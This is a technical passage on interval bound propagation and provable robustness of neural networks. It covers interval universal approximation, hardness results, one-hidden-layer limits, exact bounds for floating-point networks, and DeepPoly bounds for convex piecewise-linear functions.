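On a box $[-a, a]$, IBP bounds both steps of slice $k$ by $[0, S_k(a)]$, adds the two intervals to get $[0, 2S_k(a)]$, and clips the result. This is exact for slices entirely below height $a$, where the clip reduces the upper bound from 2 to 1, and for slices above $a$, which contribute 0. Only the slice that contains $a$ causes an error. If $a$ lies a fraction $s$ of the way up that slice, IBP counts $\min(1, 2s)$ of the slice instead of $s$, so the upper bound is too high by at most half a slice, or $h/2$. The lower bound of 0 is exact. The error is no larger for off-centre boxes, and the bounds are exact for boxes that don't contain 0 in their interior.

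The table compares upper bounds, with four slices in the last column.

| Box | True maximum | $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$ | One clip at 1 | Four slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $[-1/2, 1/2]$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $[-3/8, 3/8]$ | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

By the non-invertibility theorem, every network for $|x|$ has a box strictly inside $[-1/2, 1/2]$ on which its interval bounds reach 1/2. Adding slices shrinks the excess in the bounds but never removes it. Each slice uses five ReLUs, so an error of at most 0.01 takes 50 slices, or 250 ReLUs.

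### The construction for any continuous function

Two steps per slice were enough because $|x|$ is monotone on each side of 0. In general the region where $f$ exceeds a given height can have any shape, and Baader and colleagues cover it with boxes.

They use slices of height $\delta/2$, with boundaries $\xi_k = \min f + k\delta/2$, and build one network $n_k$ for each slice. The full network is

$$n(x) = \xi_0 + \frac{\delta}{2} \sum_k n_k(x).$$

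The interval bounds of $n_k$ must equal $[1, 1]$ on every box where $f \ge \xi_{k+1} + \delta/2$ and $[0, 0]$ on every box where $f \le \xi_k - \delta/2$. On the remaining boxes, where $f$ comes close to the slice or crosses it, the bounds only need to stay within $[0, 1]$.

These conditions imply the theorem. Suppose the minimum $l$ of $f$ on $B$ lies between $\xi_p$ and $\xi_{p+1}$. Slices $0$ to $p-2$ all return $[1, 1]$, so the lower interval bound is at least $\xi_{p-1}$, which is at least $l - \delta$. At the input where $f$ equals $l$, slices $p+2$ and higher are 0, so $n$ is at most $\xi_{p+2} \le l + \delta$, and so is the lower bound. The same argument works for the upper bound and the maximum $u$. Only the slices around $l$ and $u$ can cause errors, however many slices the box crosses, because $[0, 1]$ is roughly correct for the ones in between.

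The network $n_k$ is a sum of local bumps, clipped at 1. The construction uses a grid so fine that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ over one grid step. Each box $B$ on which $f \ge \xi_{k+1} + \delta/2$ has a smallest grid box $c$ that contains it. There are infinitely many such $B$ but only finitely many grid boxes, so the sum is finite. Each such $c$ contributes one bump $\varphi_c$, a network that equals 1 on $c$ and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points.

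If $f$ is high on $B$, some bump equals 1 on all of $B$. The other bumps are never negative, so IBP's lower bound on the sum is at least 1, and the clip returns $[1, 1]$. If $f$ is low on $B$, then $B$ lies more than a grid step away from every grid box in the collection, and all bumps return $[0, 0]$.

The construction uses a bump for every grid box because bumps for the grid cells alone are not enough for interval approximation. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that the cells are enough for ordinary approximation. But suppose $B$ straddles the border of two cells. Each cell's bump drops to 0 somewhere on $B$, and IBP adds the two minima even though they occur at different inputs, so its lower bound is 0. With one bump that covers both cells, the lower bound is 1.

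The bumps need some care too. In $m$ dimensions, $\varphi_c$ is the minimum of $2m$ ramps, one for each face of the box, followed by a ReLU. The ramps are clipped at 1, and a ReLU network for the minimum of two numbers is

$$\min(x, y) = \tfrac12\big(\rho(x+y) - \rho(-x-y) - \rho(x-y) - \rho(y-x)\big).$$

IBP is loose on this network. If one argument is at most $b$ and the other at most 1, IBP bounds their minimum only by $(b+1)/2$. Baader and colleagues compensate by making the ramps steeper. With two input variables there are four ramps, so taking their minimum requires two rounds of pairwise minima. They choose the slope so that a ramp has fallen to $-7$ one grid step outside its face. IBP's upper bound is then $-3$ after the first round and $-1$ after the second, so the final ReLU returns 0, as required.

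Their example is $f(x) = -x^3 + 3x$ on $[-2, 2]$, with $\delta = 8/5$ and five slices of height $4/5$. On $[-1, 1]$ the function ranges from $-2$ to $2$, but IBP returns $[-2, 6/5]$, so the upper bound is one slice too low. The network for the top slice is constantly 0 because it would need a box on which $f$ exceeds 2 by $4/5$, and no such box exists.

### Other activations and cheaper bumps

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to activations they call squashable. An activation $t$ is squashable if it is non-decreasing and levels off at two different finite values on the left and right, or if a network built from copies of $t$ computes a function with these properties. The sigmoid and tanh satisfy the condition directly. The ReLU is squashable because $\rho(1 - \rho(-x))$ is 0 for $x \leq -1$, rises to 1 at $x = 0$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. The same composition works for the softplus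 and ELU activations.

If $t$ levels off at 0 and 1, then $t(\mu x)$ for a large $\mu$ is close to a jump from 0 to 1 at the origin. The difference of two shifted jumps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 outside it. This difference uses $x$ twice, so IBP bounds it loosely on boxes that cross a jump, but the construction does not need tight bounds there. For a box in $m$ dimensions, Wang and colleagues add up $m$ of these differences, one for each coordinate, and use one more copy of $t$ to test whether the sum is close to $m$. If any coordinate lies well outside its interval, the sum is at most about $m - 1$.

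That last test replaces the whole tree of minima. With ReLUs, a bump uses $4m + 2$ neurons at depth 4, while the older design uses $10m - 3$ at depth $3 + \log_2 m$. The older count consists of $2m$ clips, four ReLUs for each of $2m - 1$ minima, and the final ReLU. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so every bump has a small error. To compensate, Wang and colleagues use thinner slices, of height $\delta/3$.

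### How large the networks get

Baader and colleagues leave the size of the network for later work, but it can be estimated from their explicit construction. Suppose $f$ maps the cube $[0, 1]^m$ to $[0, 1]$ and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate. For $\delta = 0.1$, there are 20 slices, and the grid has 20 steps along each axis. Each axis then contains $20 \cdot 21 / 2 = 210$ grid intervals, so a slice may need up to $210^m$ bumps, which is 210 for one input variable, 44,100 for two and about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ for ten. As $\delta$ shrinks, the size of the whole network grows roughly like $\delta^{-(2m+1)}$.

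Some of these bumps are redundant, because a bump for a large box also works for every box inside it. Keeping only the largest boxes cuts the factor for one axis from 210 to at most 20, but the growth remains exponential in $m$. The more efficient bumps of Wang and colleagues save only a constant factor.

### Why nobody can build them efficiently in general

A cleverer construction might avoid this growth for functions that a small network already computes. Wang and colleagues show that no efficient method does so in general, by studying a simpler task that they call range approximation. Given a network $f : [0,1]^m \to [0,1]$ with minimum $l$ and maximum $u$ over the whole cube, find numbers $a \le b$ with

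$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \subseteq [a, b] \subseteq [l - \delta,\; u + \delta].$$

The answer $a = b = 1/2$ is always correct when $\delta \ge 1/2$, but the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for every $\delta < 1/2$.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has $k$ clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and its negation becomes $1 - x_i$. The first gadget maps literals of at least 0.7 to values between 0.5 and 0.6, and literals of at most 0.6 to values between $-0.2$ and $-0.1$. If a clause has a true literal, its three values sum to at least $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.1$, and a second gadget outputs between $1/(2k)$ and $1/k$. If all three literals are at most 0.6, the sum is negative and the second gadget outputs $-1$ or less.

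When every clause holds, the clause outputs add up to at least $1/2$. A single failed clause makes the total negative, because the other $k - 1$ clauses contribute at most $(k-1)/k$. A final gadget amplifies this difference, so the network's maximum is above $1/2 + \delta$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $1/2 - \delta$ if it isn't. Fractional inputs can't make a variable and its negation both count as true, since $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$ are never both above 0.6. Anyone who can approximate the range can therefore decide satisfiability. With a similar encoding, they can also decide whether a formula is true under all assignments, which gives coNP-hardness.

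Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the complexity of range approximation, assuming that the inputs have finite precision and the network runs in polynomial time. They call the problem "$\Delta_2$-intermediate", meaning it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP but still inside $\Delta_2$. Their $\Delta_2$ is the intersection of $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$, two classes defined by one alternation of "there exists" and "for all". Textbooks usually reserve the symbol for a possibly smaller class, the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NP. Range approximation is also in that class, because one can approximate both ends of the range by binary search, asking the oracle whether any input produces an output above $1/2$, then above $1/4$ or $3/4$, and so on.

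The definition of range approximation doesn't involve intervals, so the hardness applies to every abstract domain (the kind of sets, such as boxes or polyhedra, that a verifier computes with). Suppose an efficient procedure could turn any network into one that some efficient relaxation bounds to within $\delta < 1/2$ on every box. Running the relaxation once on the whole cube would solve range approximation, so P would equal NP. Using a tighter relaxation or starting from a network that is already robust doesn't avoid the hardness.

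This shows only that good networks are hard to find, and small ones might still exist. A variant of the encoding makes that unlikely. It gives the network one extra on/off input for each possible clause, so that a single network covers all formulas with a given number of variables. Fixing these inputs and leaving the variables free defines a box, and an interval bound on that box decides whether the chosen formula is satisfiable. If this network had an interval approximation of polynomial size, with weights of polynomial length, one circuit of polynomial size would solve every satisfiability problem with that many variables. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuits exist.

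Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also proved it W[$\ell - 1$]-hard in the input dimension for networks with $\ell \ge 2$ layers. Under standard assumptions, this means that even for networks with one hidden layer ($\ell = 2$), no such approximation algorithm can run in time polynomial in the network's size, with a degree that doesn't depend on the input dimension.

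### When a small error does no harm

An approximation error of $\delta$ does not prevent verification when the classification margin is greater than $\delta$. Suppose a continuous function $f$ classifies inputs by its sign and has the right sign throughout the box of radius $\varepsilon$ around each of finitely many points. Let $\delta'$ be the smallest value of $|f|$ on these boxes, which is positive if $f$ is never 0 there. A network that approximates $f$ in the interval sense with $\delta < \delta'$ classifies all the points as $f$ does, and IBP proves it robust at radius $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues prove this for every squashable activation.

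For $f(x) = 1 - |x|$ and the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$ from the impossibility result, the margin at radius $\varepsilon$ is $1 - \varepsilon$. A network with $\delta < 0.1$ is therefore enough for radius 0.9, and radius 0.99 needs $\delta < 0.01$. The margin is zero at the decision boundary, so no single positive $\delta$ works for all radii below 1.

Classification with more than two classes is harder because IBP bounds each class score separately and loses track of which is largest. Wang and colleagues replace $f$ with a function that keeps the winning score and sets the others to 0. As they define it, this function jumps where two scores tie, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Replacing the winning score with its lead over the runner-up repairs the argument, because the lead is continuous and falls to 0 at a tie. A network that approximates this new function to within half of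 the smallest lead on the boxes is provably robust.

Baader and colleagues conclude that if a complete verifier (one that never fails to prove a true property) can prove an accurate trained network robust, then another network exists that is just as accurate and that IBP can prove robust. The margin argument supports this for a finite test set and a fixed radius. They add that if training fails to find such a network, either the network had too little capacity or the optimiser failed. Given the sizes above, every network small enough to store might have too little capacity.

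### One hidden layer is not enough

One hidden layer is enough for ordinary approximation, but Mirman and colleagues show that it is not enough for interval bounds. Their example uses points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with labels that alternate between $-1$ and $1$. The network must output each point's label exactly, and IBP must prove the sign of the output within radius $\alpha$ of each point. For $0 < \alpha \le 1$, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is 9 or more when $\alpha = 0.5$.

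The reason is that imprecision accumulates towards the ends of the row. A one-hidden-layer network has the form $f(x) = d + \sum_i M_i\, \rho(N_i x + b_i)$. Each neuron bends the graph of $f$ at one breakpoint and is active at every point to the right of it if $N_i > 0$, or to the left if $N_i < 0$. The neuron's strength, defined as $|M_i N_i|$, is the amount by which it changes the slope of $f$ at its breakpoint.

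For every neuron with negative $M_i$ that is active at a point labelled $1$, IBP's lower bound uses the neuron's largest value on the box, which lowers the bound by $\alpha$ times the neuron's strength. No other neuron raises the bound above $f(x) = 1$, so the bound stays positive only if the strengths of the active neurons with negative $M_i$ add up to less than $1/\alpha$.

But the alternating labels force these strengths to be large. Around each point labelled $1$, except the two outermost ones, the graph must rise from $-1$ to $1$ and then fall back to $-1$. Its slope therefore drops from at least $1$ to at most $-1$, and only neurons with negative $M_i$ bend the graph downwards. If $p$ points have the label $1$, the strengths of these neurons add up to at least $2(p - 2)$. Each of these neurons is active at the leftmost or the rightmost point labelled $1$, so at one of these two points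 the active strength is at least $p - 2$. Hence $p - 2 < 1/\alpha$, and the same holds for the points labelled $-1$. With 9 points, one label occurs at least five times, which violates this bound at $\alpha = 0.5$ because $5 - 2 = 3$ is not below $1/0.5 = 2$. The bound also rules out 7 points at this radius, slightly fewer than in the theorem.

A zigzag shows that the limit has the right order of magnitude. Let

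$$f(x) = 1 - |x| + 2\rho(|x| - 2) - 2\rho(|x| - 4) + \cdots,$$

with each term split into one neuron facing right and one facing left, and with the last bends at the points next to the outermost ones. For $\alpha < 1/2$, IBP proves this network robust for any odd number of points below $2 + 1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it handles 11 points, while the theorem rules out 25.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. The network can alternately add and subtract steps of height 2, each $2w$ wide and centred midway between two neighbouring points. On a box of radius below $1 - w$ around any of the points, every step is constant, so IBP returns exactly the label for any number of points. This works because the outer ReLU keeps each step at its full height once reached, so the step adds no width to the output interval further out.

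The requirement that the outputs equal exactly $\pm 1$ carries more weight than it seems to. Without it, one hidden layer would be enough for any number of points at any radius $\alpha < 1$. Work from left to right and place one neuron, facing right, at the right-hand edge of each box. Suppose a box has label $1$, and let $v$ be the output at its centre, $s$ the slope there and $D$ the total strength of the active neurons. A new neuron of strength $S$ with negative $M_i$ gives the next box the upper bound

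$$v + 2s - (2 - \alpha)S + \alpha(D + S) \;=\; v + 2s + \alpha D - (2 - 2\alpha)S,$$

which is negative once $S$ is large enough. The next neuron does the same with the signs reversed. The outputs grow from point to point, but all the signs are right and IBP proves them. The 2021 abstract describes the result as a limit on classifying points robustly, which is too broad if a classifier only needs the right sign. For approximating a given function, on the other hand, the size of the outputs is part of the task, and there one hidden layer really does fall short.

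## Exact interval bounds in floating-point arithmetic

Computers run networks on floating-point numbers (floats), a finite set, and round the result of every operation to a float. The approximation theorem for real arithmetic allows an error $\delta$ in the interval bounds. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues proved that this error can be zero with floats.

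**Theorem.** Let $f : \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ be any function, continuous or not, and let $\hat f$ be $f$ with its values rounded to floats. Then there is a floating-point network $\nu$ such that, for every box $B$ in $[-1, 1]^d$,

$$\nu^\#(B) = \Big[\min_{x \in B} \hat f(x),\; \max_{x \in B} \hat f(x)\Big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the floats in $B$.

A float has the form $\pm s \times 2^e$, where $s$ has one binary digit before the point and $M$ after it, and $E$ bits store the exponent. The theorem requires $E \ge 5$ and $3 \le M \le 2^{E-1}$, which covers half precision ($M = 10$), bfloat16, single precision ($M = 23$) and double precision. For ReLU networks it also holds in the two common 8-bit formats. Let $\omega$ be the smallest positive float and $\Omega$ the largest. In single precision, $\omega$ is $2^{-149}$ and $\Omega$ is just under $2^{128}$. The symbols $\oplus$, $\ominus$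 and $\otimes$ stand for addition, subtraction and multiplication followed by rounding to the nearest float. Ties round to the float whose last digit is even. IBP applies these rounded operations to the endpoints of intervals.

Rounding the weights of the real-valued construction does not prove the theorem. That construction computes the minimum of two numbers from ReLUs of $x + y$ and $x - y$. In single precision, with $x = 1$ and $y = 2^{-25}$, both expressions round to 1, so the network returns 0 instead of $2^{-25}$.

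### How rounding separates neighbouring numbers

The basic component is a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring floats. The identity activation shows most clearly how rounding makes this possible. A network with this activation only adds and multiplies by constants, so over the real numbers it is affine. Now repeat the operation

$$r(x) = \tfrac12 \otimes (x \oplus \omega).$$

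In exact arithmetic, the only fixed point of $x \mapsto (x + \omega)/2$ is $\omega$, and applying the map repeatedly to any input converges to $\omega$. The fixed points of the rounded version are 0, $\omega$ and $2\omega$. The table gives all values in multiples of $\omega$.

| $x$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x + \omega)/2$ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
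| $r(x)$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All inputs up to 0 end at 0, $\omega$ stays where it is, and everything larger ends at $2\omega$. In single precision this takes about 280 repetitions. (The published proof has all positive inputs ending at $\omega$, which overlooks the third fixed point. One more multiplication, by $5/8$, repairs it: $\tfrac58\omega$ and $\tfrac54\omega$ both round to $\omega$, and 0 stays 0.)

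Subtracting $z$ first moves the threshold to another float $z$. The difference of two distinct floats never rounds to 0, so $x \ominus z$ always has the right sign. At the end, two multiplications by powers of two scale $\omega$ up to 1, since the single factor needed, $2^{149}$, is larger than $\Omega$. The whole chain uses $x$ once and is nondecreasing in $x$, so IBP bounds it exactly, as it does the step $s$ over the real numbers.

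Other activations need a longer argument, with three conditions on the activation $\sigma$:

- It outputs exactly 0 at some float and, at another, a value $K$ with $|K|$ between roughly $2^{-M-2}$ and $5/4$. Between these two inputs, it stays between 0 and $K$.
- There are neighbouring floats $\eta < \eta^+$ at which $\sigma$ takes different values, and these values separate everything $\sigma$ does to the left of $\eta$ from everything it does to the right of $\eta^+$.
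- Moving away from $\eta$ and $\eta^+$, $\sigma$ changes at no more than a certain rate. The limit is very generous in the usual formats.

The first layer maps $z$ and the next float to $\eta$ and $\eta^+$, in either order. The following layers alternate $\sigma$ with sums whose rounding errors contract whole intervals, until every input has reached $\eta$ or $\eta^+$. The last layers map these two values to 0 and $K$. ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, ELU, Mish, softplus, sigmoid and tanh satisfy the conditions if the software returns the float nearest to the true value.

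Some activations work over the real numbers but not with floats. For example, a function that is constant on $[-\Omega, \Omega]$ and rises only outside that interval is squashable, so the real-valued theorem applies, but no finite floating-point input reaches the part where it rises. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, proved that no cosine network can give 0 and $\omega$ different outputs if it must also handle inputs up to $2^{M+3}$. Weights large enough to separate 0 and $\omega$ would overflow on the large inputs. With smaller weights, the two can stay distinct after rounding only at values so close to 0 that their cosines both round to 1. This result does not settle whether cosine works on $[-1, 1]$.

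### From thresholds to any function

Suppose for simplicity that $K = 1$. The network can test whether $x$ lies in $[a, b]$ by adding the thresholds for $x \ge a$ and $x \le b$, then applying another threshold that outputs 1 only if the sum is 2. IBP bounds this test exactly. If the input interval lies inside $[a, b]$, both thresholds return $[1, 1]$, so the result is $[1, 1]$. If it lies entirely outside, it is on one side of $[a, b]$, so one threshold returns $[0, 0]$, the sum can't reach 2, and the result is $[0, 0]$. If it overlaps partly, the result is the true range, $[0, 1]$.

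For a box in $d$ dimensions, the network adds the $d$ results and tests whether all of them are 1. The sum can be wrong when $d$ is large. In half precision, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 lies halfway between two floats and rounds back down. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the network has to add the results in groups and then combine the groups.

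To represent the indicator of an arbitrary set $S$ of inputs, the network sums one box indicator for every box inside $S$ and tests whether the sum is positive. If the input box $B$ lies inside $S$, then $B$ is itself one of these boxes, and its indicator returns $[1, 1]$. If $B$ and $S$ are disjoint, every indicator returns $[0, 0]$. In all other cases, $[0, 1]$ is correct. The sum can have an enormous number of terms, but it does not overflow if the weights are small enough, because rounding eventually makes further terms leave the sum unchanged.

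The last step cuts the range of $\hat f$ into slices, as in the real-valued construction, but now each slice is the gap between two neighbouring floats. Let $0 = z_0 < z_1 < z_2 < \cdots$ be the non-negative floats and $S_i$ the set of inputs with $\hat f(x) \ge z_i$. For a non-negative $\hat f$, the network is

$$\nu(x) = \sum_i a_i \otimes \mathbf{1}_{S_i}(x), \qquad a_i \approx z_i - z_{i-1},$$

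where $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$ is the indicator of $S_i$ and the sum runs from left to right. The $a_i$ need not be exact, because rounding moves each running total to $z_i$. If $\hat f$ ranges from $z_p$ to $z_q$ on a box, the first $p$ indicators return $[1, 1]$, the next $q - p$ return $[0, 1]$, and the rest return $[0, 0]$. The bounds add up to $[z_p, z_q]$. Over the real numbers, the error came from slices that the minimum or maximum filled only partly, and here there are none. A second sum of the same kind takes care of negative values.

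### The three points again

To try the theorem on the three points of Mirman and colleagues, for which no real-valued ReLU network is provably robust at every radius below 1, divide the coordinates by 4 so that the problem fits into $[-1, 1]$. The points are now $-\tfrac12$, $0$ and $\tfrac12$, still labelled $-1$, $1$ and $-1$, and the radii run up to $\tfrac14$. Let $q$ be the largest float below $\tfrac14$, and let

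$$\nu(x) = 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{x \ge -q} + 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{x \le q} - 3.$$

At any radius below $\tfrac14$, all floats in the middle box lie between $-q$ and $q$, so IBP returns $[1, 1]$. On each outer box, one threshold is 0 and the other is 1, so IBP returns $[-1, -1]$. The same network therefore works for every such radius.

The proof over the real numbers fails for floats at its first step, which uses continuity to conclude that the network must equal 0 at the boundary between the labels. This network jumps from 1 at $q$ to $-1$ at the next float. Forcing it to be 0 at $\pm\tfrac14$ would not fix the proof, because the inversion lemma, which pulls boxes backwards through the network, is false for floats. For example, the network that doubles its input maps $\omega$ and $2\omega$ to $2\omega$ and $4\omega$, and $3\omega$ lies strictly between these outputs. Dividing by 2 to find the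 input box gives $\tfrac32\omega$, which is not a float because there are no floats between $\omega$ and $2\omega$.

The finite set of inputs matters most here, and the example involves no rounding. The real-valued network $h_w$, built earlier from two steps, is provably robust around the middle point at radii below $1 - w/2$. The largest single-precision radius below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so with exact arithmetic and $w = 2^{-24}$, $h_w$ works at every single-precision radius below 1. Its slope at the boundary is then about 17 million. The impossibility over the real numbers concerns radii even closer to 1, where there are no single-precision floats. But rounding is essential when the activation is the identity, since nothing else in the network is nonlinear.

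### Robust classifiers and programs without branches

Suppose a classifier of any kind gives the same class to all floats within some radius of each point in a set $D$. Then some floating-point network makes the same predictions on $D$, and IBP proves it robust at the same radius. To build this network, Hwang and colleagues define one target function per class, equal to 1 near the points of that class and 0 near the others. The targets are consistent because the neighbourhoods of two points in different classes can't overlap. IBP then returns a single vector for each neighbourhood, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The real-valued version needed $\delta$ to be smaller than the classification margin, but the floating-point version doesn't depend on the margin.

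The second corollary comes from the identity activation. For every program that takes finite floats, always halts and returns finite or infinite floats, there is a straight-line program (one without branches or loops) that uses only $\oplus$, $\otimes$ and constants and returns the same outputs. IBP bounds this straight-line program exactly on every box of finite floats. The corollary excludes infinite inputs because neither operation can turn an infinite value back into a finite one.

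Hwang and colleagues compare this to Turing completeness, but it may be closer to the fact that NAND gates can compute every Boolean function. A program with a fixed number of floating-point inputs has only finitely many possible input values, so a table can replace it, and by the corollary, additions and multiplications can encode any such table.

### Size, rounding and training

These networks are also tables, and very inefficient ones. Half precision has 30,721 floats in $[-1, 1]$, which form about 472 million intervals. For the constant function 1 of one variable, each of the 15,360 sets $S_i$ is the whole domain, so the construction as written uses about 7 trillion interval indicators when a single constant would be enough. Keeping only the largest boxes would remove this redundancy. For single-precision inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the number of boxes has more than 56,000 digits.

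No construction can make the networks small for all functions. A fixed architecture with $P$ single-precision parameters computes at most $2^{32P}$ different functions, while there are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ inputs with $\pm 1$. Most labellings therefore need at least about $N/32$ parameters, which is 67 million for one single-precision input in $[-1, 1]$. This count doesn't rule out small networks for useful classifiers, which are far from arbitrary.

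The exactness also depends on the rounding mode. Verifiers that use interval arithmetic usually round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the result contains the exact real value. With this rounding, $r$ no longer gives an exact threshold. Since $r(0)$ is $\omega/2$ before rounding, the interval $[0, 0]$ becomes $[0, \omega]$, and after rescaling the threshold returns $[0, 1]$ instead of 0.

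The order of summation also matters. In half precision, $(2048 \oplus 1) \oplus 1$ is 2,048, but $2048 \oplus (1 \oplus 1)$ is 2,050. The theorem assumes left-to-right summation, whereas graphics processors often add in an order that depends on the hardware. Park and colleagues partly remove this restriction by proving that, for any given order, four layers can represent every function on a wide range of inputs, even if the software's activation functions are off by a few units in the last digit. But each network is built for one order, and the result covers outputs at single inputs, not interval bounds.

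Gradient-based training seems unlikely to find networks that work like this. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients, treats $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ as exact. For a network with the identity activation, the computed input gradient is therefore the same product of weight matrices at every input, even if the network computes $|x|$ or a threshold. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that, for ReLU and other usual activations, a network can match almost any target function while automatic differentiation returns almost any chosen input gradients, including zero everywhere. This evidence is indirect, because training uses gradients with respect to the weights. It also leaves open whether training could find a smaller network that gets exact bounds in a more ordinary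 way.

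## Linear bounds for functions of one variable

Over the real numbers, no ReLU network for $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every box. DeepPoly-0, which bounds each unstable ReLU by 0 from below and by its chord from above, gives exact bounds for the obvious network, $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$. On $[-1, 1]$, the two chords are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1, the true maximum, while IBP gives an upper bound of 2. On any box $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the chords add up to the straight line from $(l, -l)$ to $(u, u)$, so the upper bound is $\max(-l, u)$, which is exact. The lower bound of 0 is also exact. If the box lies on one side of 0, both neurons are stable and DeepPoly-0 is again exact.

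Baader and colleagues proved that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be represented by a network with exact bounds on every box, under DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 and the triangle relaxation. The same holds for a concave function $f$, since one can build the network for $-f$ and flip the sign of its output.

### One ReLU for each kink

Let $f$ be convex on $[x_0, x_n]$, with kinks at $x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}$ and slopes $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_{n-1}$ on the pieces between them. At $x_i$ the slope increases by $\gamma_i = \alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1} > 0$. Baader and colleagues encode $f$ as

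$$h(x) = b + cx + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \gamma_i\, \rho\big(\pm_i (x - x_i)\big),$$

where each sign $\pm_i$ is a free choice. With a plus sign, the ReLU opens to the right: it is 0 up to $x_i$ and then rises. With a minus sign it opens to the left. The slope increases by $\gamma_i$ at $x_i$ either way, and since $\rho(v) = v + \rho(-v)$, the two versions differ only by a linear function. Flipping a sign therefore changes only $b$ and $c$:

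$$c = \alpha_0 + \sum_{\pm_i = -} \gamma_i, \qquad b = f(x_0) - \alpha_0 x_0 - \sum_{\pm_i = -} \gamma_i x_i.$$

As an example, take the function through $(-2, 3)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$. Its slopes are $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$, so the weights at the kinks $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are 1, 2 and 2. If all three ReLUs open to the right, the network is

$$h(x) = -1 - 2x + \rho(x+1) + 2\rho(x) + 2\rho(x-1).$$

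On $[-2, 2]$ all three neurons are unstable. Each chord meets its ReLU at both ends of the box, so the sum of the chords, which is the line from $(-2, 3)$ to $(2, 4)$, meets $f$ there too. A convex function has its maximum over an interval at one of the ends, so the upper bound of 4 is exact. The same argument works for every convex $f$, every box and every choice of signs.

DeepPoly-0's lower bound is not exact. It replaces each ReLU by 0, which leaves the linear term $-1 - 2x$. The minimum of this term on $[-2, 2]$ is $-5$, but the true minimum of the function is 0. The table gives the lower bounds on $[-2, 2]$ for all eight choices of signs.

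| Directions at $-1$, $0$, $1$ | Linear term | DeepPoly-0 | DeepPoly-1 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | $-1 - 2x$ | −5 | −8 | 0 |
| right, right, left | $-3$ | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| right, left, right | $-1$ | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| right, left, left | $-3 + 2x$ | −7 | −2 | 0 |
| left, right, right | $-x$ | −2 | −7 | 0 |
| left, right, left | $-2 + x$ | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| left, left, right | $x$ | −2 | −3 | 0 |
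| left, left, left | $-2 + 3x$ | −8 | −5 | 0 |

### Opening away from the minimum

DeepPoly-0 does not give an exact lower bound for any of the eight networks. The ReLU at $-1$ should open to the left and the one at $1$ to the right, away from the minimum, but neither direction works for the ReLU at 0. If it opens to the right, the rest of the network must supply the slope $-1$ to the left of 0, and this slope remains in the lower bound. If it opens to the left, the slope $+1$ remains instead.

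Baader and colleagues solve this by placing two ReLUs at the minimum, one for each side:

$$h(x) = \rho(-x-1) + \rho(-x) + \rho(x) + 2\rho(x-1).$$

Now there is no linear term, and the lower bound on $[-2, 2]$ is 0. We can think of the minimum as a flat piece of width zero. If $f$ has a flat piece of positive width, one ReLU per kink is enough, since the ReLU at the left end is nonzero only to the left of the piece and the ReLU at the right end is nonzero only to the right.

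DeepPoly-0 also computes exact lower bounds for this network on smaller boxes. If a box contains the minimum in its interior, DeepPoly-0 bounds every ReLU below by 0 and returns the constant $b$, which is the minimum of $f$. If the box lies to the right of the minimum, the left-opening ReLUs are all 0. The right-opening ones with kinks at or before the left end $l$ are active, and DeepPoly-0 bounds the others below by 0. The resulting lower bound extends the linear piece of $f$ just to the right of $l$ across the whole box. Its slope isn't negative, so its lowest value is $f(l)$, the minimum of $f$ on the box. The argument for boxes to the left of the minimum is symmetric.

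Every choice in this construction is forced, as a tiny box around a single kink shows. Suppose the slope of $f$ changes from $p$ to $q$ at the kink, and let $\beta$ be the slope that the rest of the network contributes. DeepPoly-0 sets the ReLUs at the kink to 0, so its lower bound is a line of slope $\beta$ through the kink. Since the ReLUs have positive weights, $\beta$ lies between $p$ and $q$.

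- If $p \ge 0$, the function is lowest at the left end of the box, and the line is exact there only if $\beta = p$. The ReLU must open to the right.
- If $q \le 0$, the same reasoning gives $\beta = q$, and the ReLU must open to the left.
- If $p < 0 < q$, the kink is the minimum, and the line must be flat. With $\beta = 0$, the network needs a left-opening ReLU of weight $-p$ and a right-opening one of weight $q$.

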